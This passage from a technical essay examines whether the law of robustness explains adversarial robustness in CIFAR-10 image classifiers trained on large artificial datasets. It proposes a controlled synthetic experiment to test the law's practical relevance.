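| Network | Approximate p | Robust accuracy, 1 million artificial images | Robust accuracy, 100 million artificial images |
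|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 variant | 11 million | 56.66% | 58.50% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 37 million | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| Wide ResNet, 70 layers | 267 million | 64.20% | 66.10% |

√(nd/p) is almost ten times as large in the right column as in the left, yet every network has higher robust accuracy there. The columns come from different papers, so training differences may explain part of this improvement. Larger networks have higher robust accuracy in both columns, which is consistent with the law but also with the simpler explanation that they learn the classes better.

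### Current records and the limit near 90%

Guided by their formula, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 94-layer wide ResNet on 500 million samples. It had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A smaller network with 79 million parameters reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, just above the previous record of 71.07%. Extra data again made up for fewer parameters, as this smaller network also beat an earlier one with 267 million parameters that had reached 70.69% with less training data.

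RobustBench ranks the 94-layer network first, with a result from 2024, but the leaderboard has no entries from 2025 or 2026. A variant that filters the network's internal signals scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, the figure in Bunzel's survey, but a stronger evaluation lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

The fitted formula levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with perfect artificial images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to this limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while their record model took more than 10²¹. This extrapolation is uncertain, but human performance also suggests a limit. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the record model had got wrong. Assuming they would get all the other images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

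With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 of the images as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%, so about seven percentage points of its robust test error come from images whose original label no longer fits. Reducing L or adding parameters is unlikely to remove these errors. Invalid images can occur despite the large distances between classes that Yang and colleagues measured, since an attacked photograph can look like a cat without being close to any cat in the training set.

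Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models under six kinds of attack, including geometric masks and changes of artistic style. In their fits, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the attacks' success rate by 13.4 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in data lowered it by 3.2. These attacks have no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the results are not evidence about the Lipschitz constant.

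### Do networks trained on artificial images fit the noise?

The law applies to the networks of Bartoldson and colleagues only if their training error is below the noise level, which is doubtful. In the experiments behind the fitted formula, each network was trained on each image about once. Before that, the image is as new to the network as a test image, so the average loss over such images cannot be below the noise level. Training on an image can lower the loss on it afterwards, but a single update gives the network little opportunity to memorise a wrong label.

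The number of parameters per image also varies greatly. The smallest network had 0.06 for each of 100 million images, too few to store their labels. The largest had 63 for each of 5 million images, which would be more than enough if it trained on them repeatedly.

One in eight of the record network's training samples was a real CIFAR-10 image. If these samples covered the 50,000 real images evenly, each real image appeared about 1,250 times, while each of the 300 million artificial images appeared once or twice. The network could therefore have memorised wrong labels only among the real images. But memorising them can't be essential to high robust accuracy, because another network, trained on artificial images alone, reached 71.7%.

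One could settle the matter by comparing a trained network's clean loss on the images it has seen with its loss on fresh images from the same generator. If the two agree, the network has not fitted noise to any relevant degree, and the law does not constrain it. The best results on CIFAR-10 would then come from networks outside the law's scope.

### A direct test

Artificial data could remove most of the uncertainties in these comparisons. Suppose there are two classes, each with inputs distributed uniformly on its own sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the spheres are far enough apart for a function with a small Lipschitz constant to separate them. Isoperimetry then holds within each class, with a known dimension. Flipping one training label in ten at random gives σ² = 0.36.

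With n = 10,000 examples, one would train two-layer networks of increasing width on squared error and stop each at the same clean training error, say 0.2. This fixes ε at 0.16, so that only p changes. Without constants and logarithms, the law gives:

| Hidden units | Approximate p | (ε/σ) · √(nd/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20,000 | 6.0 |
| 80 | 80,000 | 3.0 |
| 320 | 320,000 | 1.5 |
| 1,280 | 1,280,000 | 0.75 |
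| 5,120 | 5,120,000 | 0.37 |

Such an experiment can test only the rate, because the theorem's constants are too small to be informative and its explicit condition would require about 4.5 million examples in this set-up. The upper rows matter most, since in the bottom rows separating the two classes may require a larger Lipschitz constant L than fitting the noise does.

Each network needs a lower bound on L, from a search for steep points, and a guaranteed upper bound. Since the law predicts a factor of 2 between neighbouring rows, the two bounds should differ by a much smaller factor. Semidefinite methods may achieve this for the narrower networks. For wider ones, it may be easier to build networks with orthogonal layers and a fixed L, then look for the smallest one that reaches a training error of 0.2. Halving L should then require at least about four times as many parameters.

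The attacker should use the Euclidean norm, and the experimenter should record robust test error separately from the Lipschitz constant L. Measuring robust test error against the true class would keep the flipped labels from adding a constant to every result. Training each network with and without an attacker would show what adversarial training contributes. A second set of networks, trained on correct labels, is needed as a control, because any benefit of size that remains in those networks does not come from label noise.

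Varying n and d as well would make the test much more specific. The law depends on n, d and p only through nd/p, apart from logarithmic factors. If the law determines how steep trained networks are, then doubling n should have the same effect on L as halving p.

### Results that would count against the law's relevance

The theorem is proved, so no measurement can refute it. If a network appeared to violate it, the likely cause would be an error in the estimate of L or data that do not satisfy the assumptions. Experiments can show whether trained networks come close enough to the bound for it to matter.

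If L stayed the same or rose as p increased at a fixed training error, the networks would be steeper than the law requires, for reasons such as the activation function or the optimiser. Bombari and colleagues proved that this happens with random features, so finding it in one architecture would not support a general conclusion. Finding it across several architectures and training methods would mean that the law is of little use for understanding the networks people train.

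L might instead fall as predicted while robust test error stayed the same. The law would then correctly describe how steep trained networks are, but that steepness would not cause their errors under attack. This could happen if the networks were steepest between the classes, at points the attacker cannot reach.

A third possibility is that the networks with the lowest robust test error always finish training with their training error above the noise level. Large data sets and early stopping both make this more likely. The law would still explain why fitting noise requires a large network or a large Lipschitz constant, but it would not set a minimum size for a robust network, because the best networks would not fit the noise.

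The control could also weaken the case if larger networks gained as much robustness on correct labels as on noisy ones. Their advantage would then need an explanation that does not involve noise, such as the more complicated boundary that Mądry and colleagues proposed. But if the advantage appeared only with noisy labels, and L and robust test error both followed nd/p, the results would support the law's practical relevance much more strongly than the MNIST comparison does.
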